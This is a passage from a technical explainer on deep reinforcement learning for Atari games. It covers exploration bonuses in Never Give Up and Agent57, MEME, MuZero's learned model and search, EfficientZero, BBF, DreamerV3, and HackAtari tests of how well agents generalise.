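Episodic novelty measures how different the current screen is from those the agent has already seen in the episode. The agent starts each episode with an empty memory and adds a short numerical description of every screen to it. It compares the newest description with its nearest neighbours in the memory and gives each neighbour a similarity between 0 and 1. It uses the sum of these similarities in place of the visit count N, and the reward is roughly 1/√N. With ten neighbours, a screen that exactly matches all of them gets a reward of about 0.3, while one at a typical distance from all of them gets about 10.

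The descriptions come from a network trained to work out which action the agent took between two successive screens. Anything the agent does not influence is useless for this task, so the network tends to leave it out. The researchers tested the idea in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Agents with these learned descriptions explored each branch to its end before turning back. Agents with untrained descriptions, or with random network distillation alone, learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode, but did not explore. They could keep producing new screens by stepping back and forth between two squares.

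The lifelong novelty multiplier comes from random network distillation. It equals 1 when the prediction error is average for the screens seen so far, and increases by 1 for each standard deviation above that. The formula keeps it between 1 and 5, so the bonus for a room the agent has never seen in training can be up to five times the bonus for a familiar one. When everything has become familiar, the multiplier is 1, and the episodic bonus still rewards the agent for exploring in each new game.

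Because this bonus never disappears, an agent trained on it would keep exploring after it had learned where the points were. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only to score points, but it shares the network's weights with the others and can use skills they learned by exploring.

Never Give Up builds on R2D2, a version of DQN with a short-term memory. In R2D2, 256 copies of the agent play at once, and a central network learns from their pooled experience. After 35 billion frames per game (18.5 years of play), Never Give Up averaged 10,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 on Pitfall. No earlier agent had scored above zero on Pitfall without demonstrations, hand-made features or resets.

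The two parts of the bonus did not help on every game. In a version with a single policy, removing the lifelong part cut the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised it on Pitfall from 9,400 to 15,200. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that Pitfall's on-screen timer makes familiar rooms look new, and that the bonus for new rooms is too small because many of them look alike. The bonus also hurt scores on some ordinary games. On Breakout, the full agent scored 533 against R2D2's 838, and on Surround it did no better than random play. The full agent beat the human reference on 51 games and R2D2 did so on 52, so curiosity's gains on some games were offset by losses on others.

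### What Agent57 added

Agent57 keeps this bonus and the 32 policies, and makes four changes.

Agent57 gives its policies a wider range of discount factors than Never Give Up did. A reward *t* decisions ahead is weighted by γᵗ, so the agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions. Never Give Up used values of γ from 0.99 to 0.997, for horizons of about 7 to 22 seconds. Agent57 goes up to 0.9999, or about 11 minutes. The policies that explore most have the short horizons, because novelty rewards arrive constantly, and the policies that give the most weight to points have the long ones.

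It also uses separate networks for the two kinds of reward. One estimates future return from points and the other from novelty, and the agent chooses actions by adding the two estimates, with the novelty estimate weighted by β. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in an empty room with one coin, where picking up the coin earns a point and ends the episode. A policy that maximizes points should go straight to the coin, while one that maximizes novelty should avoid it and visit every other square. As the researchers increased the weight on novelty, the single network of Never Give Up increasingly failed to learn to go straight to the coin, while separate networks learned both behaviours.

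A bandit chooses which policy to play in each episode. (A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to discover, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines.) Never Give Up had used all 32 policies equally often, even in games where exploring had stopped being useful. In Agent57, each of the 256 copies keeps a record of its recent episodes and favours the policy with the highest value of

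average recent score + 1/√(number of recent episodes with that policy)

The second term is another count-based bonus, this one for trying out policies. Half the time, the copy picks a policy at random instead of using the formula. Old episodes drop out of the record because the policies keep changing as the network learns. In Gravitar, the bandit used for evaluation at first tended to choose exploratory policies with short horizons, and later chose less exploratory policies with long horizons.

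The last change is a longer training window. The network trains on sequences of 160 decisions (about 11 seconds of play) instead of 80 (about five seconds), so it can learn to remember things for longer.

The ablations, in which the researchers tested partial versions of the agent, show that different games needed different changes.

| Game | Human | Never Give Up + bandit | Never Give Up + separate networks | Agent57, short window | Agent57 |
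|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −4,337 | −4,052 | −19,818 | −4,279 | −4,203 |
| Surround | 6.5 | −7.6 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 43,964 | 44,771 | 17,254 | 44,200 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 43,823 | 63,953 | 80,582 | 79,716 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 7,620 | 11,540 | 7,967 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 2,980 | 15,195 | 16,403 | 18,756 |

Agent57 needed the bandit and its long horizons to do well on Skiing, and separate networks to do well on Surround. The longer window helped most on Solaris. On a set of ten difficult games, removing the separate networks lowered Agent57's capped mean by more than 20%. The differences on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are less reliable because results varied greatly between runs, and Agent57's average on Pitfall has a standard deviation of nearly 10,000.

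The value of curiosity is clearest when Agent57 is compared with R2D2 plus a bandit that chooses only the discount factor. The R2D2 agent has no novelty bonus, yet it passed the human reference on 54 of the 57 games. The three it failed were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, which are all hard exploration games. Its median score across all 57 games was 2,358%, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. The bonus was therefore essential for three games but probably lowered the score slightly on a typical game.

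### Why Skiing took 78 billion frames

Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of continuous play per game. The hard exploration games took longer, and Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or 41 years.

Skiing adds its penalties for missed gates only at the finish, so the delay came from long-term credit assignment, not exploration. Suppose the agent misses a gate 40 seconds, or 600 decisions, before the finish. At the moment of the mistake, the penalty has a weight of 0.2% with γ = 0.99, 16% with γ = 0.997, and 94% with γ = 0.9999. With a short horizon, the agent may even learn to put off the finish, because the reward in Skiing is always negative and heavy discounting makes later penalties count for less. That would explain why Never Give Up with separate networks but no bandit scored −19,818, worse than the −17,098 of random play.

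With a long horizon, the return depends on everything that happens over hundreds of decisions, so it varies a lot from one descent to the next. The agent therefore needs many descents to detect the effect of any one turn. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give this variance as the reason Skiing took so much data. The human reference score is also unusually strong on this game, at −4,337 when the best possible score is −3,272.

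Results from agents without curiosity confirm the diagnosis. R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 averaged −4,596 on Skiing, close to the human score, although the same setting made it unstable across the full set of games. R2D2 with the bandit reached −3,851, better than Agent57's score.

### The objection about sticky actions

Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed Go-Explore, published their results on the same games at about the same time. They did not accept that Agent57 had met the standard, because it was tested under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions". Agent57's games began with up to 30 idle actions, but sticky actions were off in both training and testing. Ecoffet and colleagues left all results obtained under such conditions out of their comparison with earlier work.

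The objection is fair, given how well the Brute did by replaying memorised moves. It applies less to Agent57 than to the Brute, because Agent57's network reads the screen and most of its copies regularly take random actions during training. But that doesn't show how much its scores would fall under sticky actions. Even with the easier rules, Agent57 scored 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about a fifth of what Go-Explore's policies scored with sticky actions and no domain knowledge. Go-Explore also did better on Skiing, with −3,660.

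The best evidence that the approach works with sticky actions comes from Agent57's successor, MEME. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) used sticky actions in both training and testing, and MEME still passed the human reference on all 57 games. It needed 505 million frames, compared with 390 million without sticky actions, and its mean score fell from 4,087% to 3,463%. The researchers attribute the lower score to the network that predicts the agent's actions. When the game repeats an old action, that network trains on the action the agent chose instead of the one the game executed.

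### How MEME cut the cost

MEME needed 390 million frames, or 75 days of play, a two-hundredth of the 41 years that Agent57 needed. That ratio compares each agent's slowest game. On the same game, MEME needed fewer frames by a median factor of 35, ranging from 9 on Road Runner to 721 on Skiing. The Skiing factor implies that MEME needed about 108 million frames on that game.

Kapturowski and colleagues kept the Never Give Up bonus almost unchanged. Most of their changes let the agent learn more from each frame, or keep learning stable when it does:

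- **Faster targets.** DQN and its descendants calculate the target for each update from an older, frozen copy of the network, which keeps learning stable but delays news of a reward on its way back to earlier moves. MEME uses the current network instead. To prevent runaway errors, it skips an update if its estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away.
- **Equal scales.** Policies with different horizons and novelty weights have returns of very different sizes. MEME divides each policy's errors by their usual size, so that the largest do not dominate training.
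- **A deeper network.** The researchers used a design from image recognition that can be deep without the normalisation layers such networks usually need, which had harmed learning in their early tests.
- **A steadier policy.** The action with the highest estimated value can change from one update to the next. MEME trains a separate output to imitate these choices, which averages out the changes.

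MEME also trains all its policies on every stretch of play, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. A new rule for estimating returns also lets MEME carry rewards further back in time. In ablations on eight games, going back to the frozen copy and removing the safeguard hurt performance most. The new return rule helped most where rewards were rare or late.

Since MEME's exploration bonus is nearly the same as Agent57's, most of Agent57's 78 billion frames must have gone to slow learning from experience and not to the search. Go-Explore and GowU also used much more play to train a policy than to find the route. Now that learning is faster, exploration is again the bottleneck, and Private Eye, Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge are among the last games on which MEME passes the human reference. MEME still starts from nothing on each game, and its 75 days of play are far longer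 than the minutes a person takes to begin making progress. The researchers had also tuned its settings on eight of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Skiing.

### When novelty is only noise

MEME left open whether novelty is the right thing to reward. Random network distillation removes chance from the prediction task, but television static and the colour-changing walls of the test maze still produce screens the agent has never seen. The action-guessing network in Never Give Up filters out what the agent cannot influence, but it offers less protection if the agent holds the remote control, because a random picture that appears when the agent presses a button is a consequence of its own action.

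Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead. Their method, learning-progress monitoring, trains one network to predict the next screen and a second to predict how large an error the first network's previous version would have made. The bonus is

expected error before the latest update − actual error after it

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Static is as unpredictable after the update as before it, so the bonus averages zero. Something the network can learn earns a bonus until the network has learned it.

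The method still explored well when the researchers added noise. They tested it in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible positions and no reward from the environment. It visited 1,434 positions on average when one wall showed static, and 1,340 when the idle action brought up a random photograph. It was the best method in both cases, but a rival that rewards distance from earlier states was slightly better in the maze without noise. In a simpler task, driving a car in a valley, its coverage fell only from 77% to 67% with added noise, while that of random network distillation fell from 46% to 28%. Its robustness again came with weaker results without noise, where four of the six rivals covered more ground.

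On Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues report that their agent began to score substantially within 20 million steps, compared with 40 to 50 million for random network distillation. If a step is one four-frame action, that is about 15 days of play instead of one to one and a half months. Their own version of Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against Never Give Up, because the original had no public code to copy and trained for 35 billion frames.

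In theory, a bonus that rewards what the agent learns may also fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2016 that information gain, a standard measure of how much a model learns from an observation, can shrink as fast as 1/N, and that a bonus which fades this quickly cannot guarantee near-optimal exploration. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their bonus is never smaller than a fixed fraction of the information gain. The bonus may therefore fade more slowly than information gain, but the proof does not guarantee it. Their experiment on Montezuma's Revenge covers only the early part of the game, so it does not show whether the bonus would last through the later rooms.

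## The case for learning a model and planning with it: MuZero and its successors

Agent57 has to play the game to find out where an action leads. An agent that could predict the consequences of its actions could test most of them by calculation, so it should need less real play. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, suggested that prediction is partly why people learn games so fast. A new player already expects planes to fly, balls to roll and bullets to destroy aliens. An agent with a learned model can make similar predictions, although it first has to learn them from the game. Researchers call such agents model-based, and those that don't plan with a model, such as DQN and Agent57, model-free.

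### Practising inside a predicted video

SimPLe, a program by Kaiser and colleagues, applies this idea directly. Its network predicts the next frame and the reward from four frames and an action, and the agent trains with PPO in the predicted game. The program goes through 15 rounds of playing the real game, improving the model and training the policy inside the model. In total, the agent makes about 100,000 decisions in the real game and 15.2 million in the predicted one, about 150 times as many.

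Each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors build up. SimPLe limits this by restarting the predicted game from a recorded real state, typically every 50 steps. Predicting whole screens also wastes effort, because most of a screen is background. In Pong, the ball decides the game but covers only a few pixels. Kaiser and colleagues had to make training ignore any pixel that the network already predicted well enough.

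The SimPLe experiments became a standard test, the Atari 100k benchmark. An agent may make 100,000 decisions per game, which is 400,000 frames or 1 hour 51 minutes of play. The benchmark has 26 games, chosen because SimPLe or Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, could do better than random play within that limit. This rule excludes most of the hard exploration games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, though Private Eye is included.

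In the first comparison, SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow on almost every game. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, and each method won on 13 of the 26 games. SimPLe's advantage over PPO also disappeared by 500,000 training decisions. These results showed that an agent could learn from play simulated by a learned model, but not that it learned faster than a well-tuned agent without a model.

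### What MuZero predicts

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which was developed from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads, but MuZero has to learn this. It learns to predict only what its planning requires, which does not include the screen image.

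MuZero has three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The **representation function** *h* turns the last 32 frames and actions into a hidden state, a block of 9,216 numbers.
- The **dynamics function** *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The **prediction function** *f* takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the return expected from there).

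For imagined step *k*, with action *a*, hidden state *s*, reward *r*, policy *p* and value *v*, the model is

s⁰ = h(recent frames and actions)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function *h* runs once, on real frames. After that, *g* takes its own output as input, so the agent can follow any sequence of imagined actions without seeing another frame.

To train the networks, MuZero picks a moment in a recorded game and applies *g* five times, using the five actions the agent actually took next. It adds up the errors over the starting point and the five imagined steps:

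loss = sum over k = 0 to 5 of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large weights

The target for the reward is the points the agent scored at that step. The target for the value is the discounted points from the next ten decisions, plus an estimate of the return after them. The policy's target comes from the search described below.

This loss does not compare hidden states with screens. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the idea value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent if a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real game, whatever else the model leaves out. MuZero therefore avoids SimPLe's problem with backgrounds, but its training also does little to make it represent anything that has not yet affected the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that has never picked up the key cannot learn from the reward that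 the key matters.

### A small search by hand

Before each decision in an Atari game, MuZero runs 50 simulations. Each one starts from the current state and follows imagined moves until it reaches a move that the search has not tried. The model predicts the reward and value there, and the search adds the resulting return to the running average of every move along the path. At each branch, it chooses the action with the highest

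Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the action's average return so far, P is its probability under the policy network, and N is the number of times this search has tried it there. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the actions at that branch. (In the full formula, 1.25 is a number that grows with the total visits, but it hardly changes within 50 simulations.) The Q term favours actions that have turned out well, and the other term favours actions that look likely but have had few tries.

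Suppose a figure faces a rolling skull and can either walk or jump. The policy network gives walking a probability of 0.7 and jumping 0.3. This example leaves out discounting and MuZero's rescaling of Q.

| Simulation | Score for walking | Score for jumping | Imagined moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | walk | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.38 | walk, walk | 0 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.53 | jump | 0.6 |
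| 4 | 0.56 | 0.92 | jump, walk | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.05 | jump, walk, walk | 1 |

The first choice is a tie, which in this example goes to the more probable action, walking. The network gives the position after one step a value of 0.1. In the second simulation, the figure walks on into the skull, and walking's average drops to (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. Jumping now has the higher score because the search has not tried it yet. The third simulation tries it and returns 0.6, the value of the position after the jump. In the fourth, the model predicts that walking on after the jump earns a point, which raises jumping's average to (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8.

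After five simulations, the search has tried walking twice and jumping three times. MuZero picks its real action at random in proportion to these counts, so it jumps with a probability of 60%. Later in training, it picks the most-tried action more often than its share of the counts. The policy network is also trained to match the counts, which moves its probabilities from 70:30 in favour of walking towards 40:60. The policy has improved without the figure losing another life, although the model could predict the collision only because the figure had hit the skull in earlier games.

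### The results and their cost

The main version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to 10.6 years of play, which 40 of Google's specialised chips processed in 12 hours. With 50 simulations per decision, it planned through up to 250 billion imagined steps. Its median score over the 57 games was 2,041%. R2D2, the model-free agent that Agent57 builds on, scored 1,921% using 37.5 billion frames. Neither training nor testing included sticky actions.

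MuZero beat the human reference on 51 games. It failed on these six, all of which Agent57 later passed:

| Game | Random play | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

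MuZero's fifth-percentile human-normalised score across the 57 games, which reflects how it does on its worst games, is about 0.03%. Its score of zero on Pitfall counts as 3.4% only because random play loses points. Schrittwieser and colleagues also started the games from positions that human experts had reached. MuZero then averaged −801 on Pitfall, worse than random play's −349. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 57 points, compared with 4,182 for people, so starting further into the game did not solve the problem.

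A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames per game, 1% as many as the main version. It searches recorded positions again with the latest network, which gives it better policy targets from old play. It also trains on each recorded state twice on average, while the main version used about one state in ten. Its median score was 731%, about a third of the main version's. The best model-free agent compared at the same number of frames had a median of 431%.

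Planning helped MuZero during training. When the researchers trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with R2D2's model-free objective and no search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But a fully trained MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead. More simulations improved its Atari scores only slightly, and the benefit stopped at about 100, but in Go longer searches kept making it stronger. So in Atari, the search is mainly useful for producing better training targets for the policy network.

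### Why MuZero misses distant rewards

The loss explains much of the failure on Montezuma's Revenge. If the agent has never scored, a model that predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere has no reward or value error, even if it represents ladders, ropes and the key badly.

The search cannot make up for this. If every return in the skull example were zero, Q would be zero for both actions, and only P and N would affect the choice. In 50 simulations, the search would then try walking 35 times and jumping 15 times, the same 70:30 split it started with, so the policy network would be trained to match the policy it already had.

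In practice the value estimates are never exactly equal, which may make the problem worse. MuZero rescales Q so that the lowest value in the search tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which lets the same formula work in games with very different scores. Without any real rewards, though, the rescaling can turn a meaningless difference of 0.001 into a strong preference, and the policy then trains on that preference.

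The formula's exploration term encourages variety only among imagined moves. Its N counts tries within the current search and resets to zero at the next decision, whereas the N in the novelty bonus β/√N counts real visits over the whole of training. MuZero gives an action no extra credit for leading to a room the agent has never entered. Apart from the exploration term, it explores by choosing actions partly at random, which is the dithering that fails on long chains.

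The model also learns only from places the agent has visited. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. The pictures were mostly accurate for positions typical of recent play. They were worse for positions from the beginning of training, which the agent no longer visited, with bricks missing in Breakout and ghosts missing in Ms. Pac-Man. This looks like the forgetting behind what Go-Explore calls detachment, and it suggests that predictions about rooms the agent has never seen would be worse still.

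Guei and colleagues also found that in the three Atari games they tested, the predictions became much less accurate beyond five imagined steps, the number used in training. Five steps are a third of a second of play, while reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge may take a hundred or more. MuZero still played well because averaging over many simulations corrected some of the errors, although very large searches lowered its performance. None of the three was a hard exploration game. Beyond the range of its search, MuZero relies on the value network, which cannot learn that the key is worth anything until the agent has collected it.

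### Human scores after two hours of play

MuZero does poorly on the Atari 100k benchmark, even though the games are easier to explore. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, measured a median score of 23% for their own implementation. They argued that a few numbers for reward, value and policy give the model too little to learn from, especially when rewards are rare. Their agent, EfficientZero, makes three changes:

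- **Consistency.** The hidden state that *g* predicts for the next step should match the one that *h* produces from the next real screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, even when the agent scores nothing.
- **Total reward.** When a ball in Pong is flying past the bat, it is easy to see that the player will lose a point but hard to say at exactly which step. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over a stretch of imagined steps.
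- **Corrected targets.** Recorded rewards reflect the policy the agent had at the time, which may have been much worse. For older recordings, EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a new search to estimate the rest.

EfficientZero reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%, and it beat the human reference on 14 of the 26 games. The human tester had also practised for about two hours. DQN had a similar median, 96%, after 500 times as much play. EfficientZero's median was 34% without the consistency term, 55% when the agent predicted rewards step by step, and 84% without the corrected targets.

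*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the median to 129% and the mean to 243%. Its search compares a few sampled actions and repeatedly drops the weaker ones. It estimates the value of an old position by running a new search and averaging the returns from all the imagined paths. These averages are unreliable while the model is still poor, so it uses recorded rewards early in training and for the most recent play.

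The consistency term removes one cause of MuZero's failure, since the model no longer depends on reward to learn how the game works. That seems not to have been the main cause, because EfficientZero still scored only 97 on Private Eye, the hard exploration game left in the benchmark. EfficientZero V2 scored 100, about a seven-hundredth of the human score. V2 also scored zero on Freeway, where the chicken earns a point only by crossing the whole road. A better model of familiar places did not lead these agents to distant rewards within two hours of play.

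### Similar efficiency without planning

In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached EfficientZero's level with BBF, an agent that estimates action values as DQN does and never plans. On the Atari 100k benchmark, BBF's average score over the middle half of its runs was 104.5% of the human reference, compared with 102.0% for EfficientZero. BBF also had the higher mean, but EfficientZero had the higher median and beat the human reference on 14 games, compared with 12 for BBF. BBF needed far less hardware, taking 10 hours on half a graphics processor, while EfficientZero took about 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and 512 processor cores.

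BBF updates its network eight times per decision, 32 times as often as DQN. That much training on so little play usually makes a network fit its early experience too closely. To counter this, BBF periodically replaces part of what the network has learned with random weights and trains it again on the recorded play. After each partial restart, BBF first learns from rewards up to ten decisions ahead, so that a reward quickly affects the estimated value of earlier decisions. It then shortens this to three decisions, which makes the estimates more accurate. BBF's network is also much larger than DQN's, but the performance of BBF's predecessor collapsed when researchers enlarged its network, so size alone does not explain the result.

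Like EfficientZero, BBF still trains its network to predict its own future description of the screen, and removing this task lowered its scores substantially. BBF uses these predictions only to learn a better description of the game, not to compare possible actions.

This weakens the argument that agents need less play because they can search through imagined moves. Predicting what comes next and learning more from each frame both clearly help when play is limited, but an agent can do both without that search, at least in games where random play soon finds a reward. Both approaches also struggle when rewards are hard to find, as BBF's score of only 41 on Private Eye shows.

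Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF with sticky actions on 29 Atari games outside the original 26. These 29 were considerably harder for it, but on both sets BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN after 200 million frames.

### Planning to reach the unknown

These results do not rule out using a model to explore. Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm did so in 2002 by planning a route to states it had not tried enough. On a chain of 20 steps, an agent that knows the first 12 can use its model to work out those 12 actions immediately and then try something new. By contrast, a novelty bonus like Agent57's rewards the agent only after it arrives somewhere new, and the agent then has to learn from repeated play how to get back.

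E3 keeps a table of known states. With images, an agent needs another way to measure how much its model can be trusted, but MuZero's dynamics function gives a single prediction with no indication of confidence. To address this in future work, Kaiser and colleagues suggested using either a model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights or an ensemble of several models trained on the same task.

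Disagreement among an ensemble of models can measure uncertainty. If five models have trained on a corridor the agent has crossed a thousand times, they will all predict nearly the same next screen. But if the agent has never opened the door at the end, one model may predict another corridor behind it, another a wall and a third a treasure. An agent that treats disagreement as an intrinsic reward can plan a route to the door and open it. This agent should be less attracted to television static than one that seeks prediction errors, because after enough training all five models should predict the same average grey, even though none can predict the next picture.

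Planning far ahead is difficult because a model's errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets a sequence of 100 steps entirely right only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 0.6% of the time. An agent can correct its course by planning again from each new screen, but it still has to detect that something unknown lies 100 steps away. It could train a value network to estimate the uncertainty beyond the range of its search, but learning to pass that signal back would require some of the experience that planning was meant to save. The models' predictions may also match and all be wrong.

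### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known success of a learned model on a task with rare rewards came in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game in which players gather materials and make tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

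DreamerV3's model compresses each screen into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to rebuild the screen from the code. The agent trains on imagined sequences of 16 steps that start from recorded moments of play. In the real game it follows its policy without search. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended mostly on learning to rebuild the input, and much less on learning to predict reward and value. DreamerV3 can therefore learn how a world works before it has scored, as EfficientZero can.

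DreamerV3, however, explores through a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions random, not by using its model to look for unknown places. It scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged, so the bonus has more influence while rewards are rare. On a simulated task with rare rewards, in which a cart must swing a pole upright, DreamerV3 scored 392 and EfficientZero V2 scored 764 with the same amount of experience.

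Random exploration was enough in Minecraft partly because the agent earns rewards along the way. It must obtain 12 items in sequence, ending with an iron pickaxe and a diamond. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to pass all five obstacles before it scores. Minecraft is harder in that every episode takes place in a new random world, so the agent can't memorise a route. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.

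Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, not counting the time they spent learning the game. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found a diamond. In tests on other tasks, larger versions of DreamerV3 needed less play to learn, so its need for experience may partly depend on the size of its network.

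Later systems have improved the models further. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues tested a model-based agent on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that requires deep exploration. The agent earned 69.66% of the possible reward after one million steps.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) obtained diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned its model and a first policy from recordings of human play, then improved the policy inside the model. During tests, a series of prompts guided it through the intermediate tasks. This is strong evidence that an agent can practise a long task in a learned model and then carry it out in the real game. But the human recordings had already shown Dreamer 4 parts of the game that an agent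 starting from nothing would have had to find by exploring.

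## Why each new game is learned from nothing

MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each of the 57 Atari games, a total of 1.14 trillion frames, or about 600 years of play. Its networks started each game without anything learned from the others. Go-Explore and Agent57 also start from scratch on every game.

### What passes from one game to the next

| System | Kept for the next game | Discarded |
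|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore | The search procedure, the rule for choosing cells, most training settings | The archive and its saved routes, the size of the shrunken screen, the reward scale, the trained policy |
| Agent57 | The network design, the 32 pairs of novelty weight and discount factor, the other settings | The value networks, the networks that measure novelty, the replay memory, the bandit's records |
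| MuZero | The network design, the search formula, the training settings | The learned model, the policy and value networks, the replay memory |

The replay memory stores recorded play for the network to train on. MuZero's holds up to 125,000 sequences of 200 decisions each, or about 19 days of play.

The settings reflect what the researchers, rather than the agents, learned from other games. Schrittwieser and colleagues took MuZero's network design from AlphaZero and its discount factor from R2D2. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reused most of Never Give Up's settings for Agent57, and chose the bandit's settings after trying several values.

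Some of what the systems discard would be useless in another game. Neither Go-Explore's archive of Pitfall screens nor an estimate of how familiar those screens are would help an agent explore a different game. The policy and the model might be more useful. The player's character climbs ladders and jumps over obstacles in both Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, so an agent that had learned these skills in Pitfall could in principle reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge with much less trial and error.

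### A benchmark that gives no credit for transfer

The simplest reason agents learn each game from nothing is that the benchmark doesn't reward reusing what they learned in another. It scores an agent on each game separately, after training on that game. If training on Montezuma's Revenge let an agent master Pitfall in ten minutes, it would get the same human-normalised score as an agent that took ten years to play equally well.

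The convention against game-specific information also discourages transfer. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list "privileged pre-training", along with hand-made features and domain knowledge, as ways to side-step the exploration problem. Schrittwieser and colleagues applied the convention strictly. They rejected rescaling MuZero's value estimates by the highest possible score in each game because it would have given MuZero prior knowledge of the game.

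Training a new agent from scratch on each game is a choice of experimental protocol. It shows what a learning method can do by itself, and it lets laboratories run all 57 games at once. But it tests only whether one method can learn many games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, distinguish this from a second kind of generality, whether an agent that has learned one task can cope with a variation of it.

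### What happens when a familiar game changes

Blüml and colleagues tested the second kind with HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games. The source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run. Most of the changes make a game easier or only alter its appearance.

In Pong, for example, the opponent's bat follows the height of the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the bat. The "lazy enemy" version freezes the opponent's bat while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, but the agent can no longer locate it by watching the bat.

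The researchers tested agents that had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, with sticky actions on. The table shows scores before and after each change for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
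| Boxing | The agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | The bat and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All the bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| River Raid | Different colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
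| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The PPO agents received the games as greyscale images, so making the ball red changed only its brightness. That change cut the score from 391 to 4. A reusable concept of a ball would still have worked. Recolouring the bricks did little harm, so the agents were more sensitive to some parts of the image than to others.

Kangaroo shows a different problem. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen and also earns points for punching the monkeys that attack her. Removing the monkeys and falling coconuts makes the way up safe, yet the agents scored almost nothing in that version. Blüml and colleagues attribute the low scores to the agents having learned to fight the monkeys instead of rescuing the joey.

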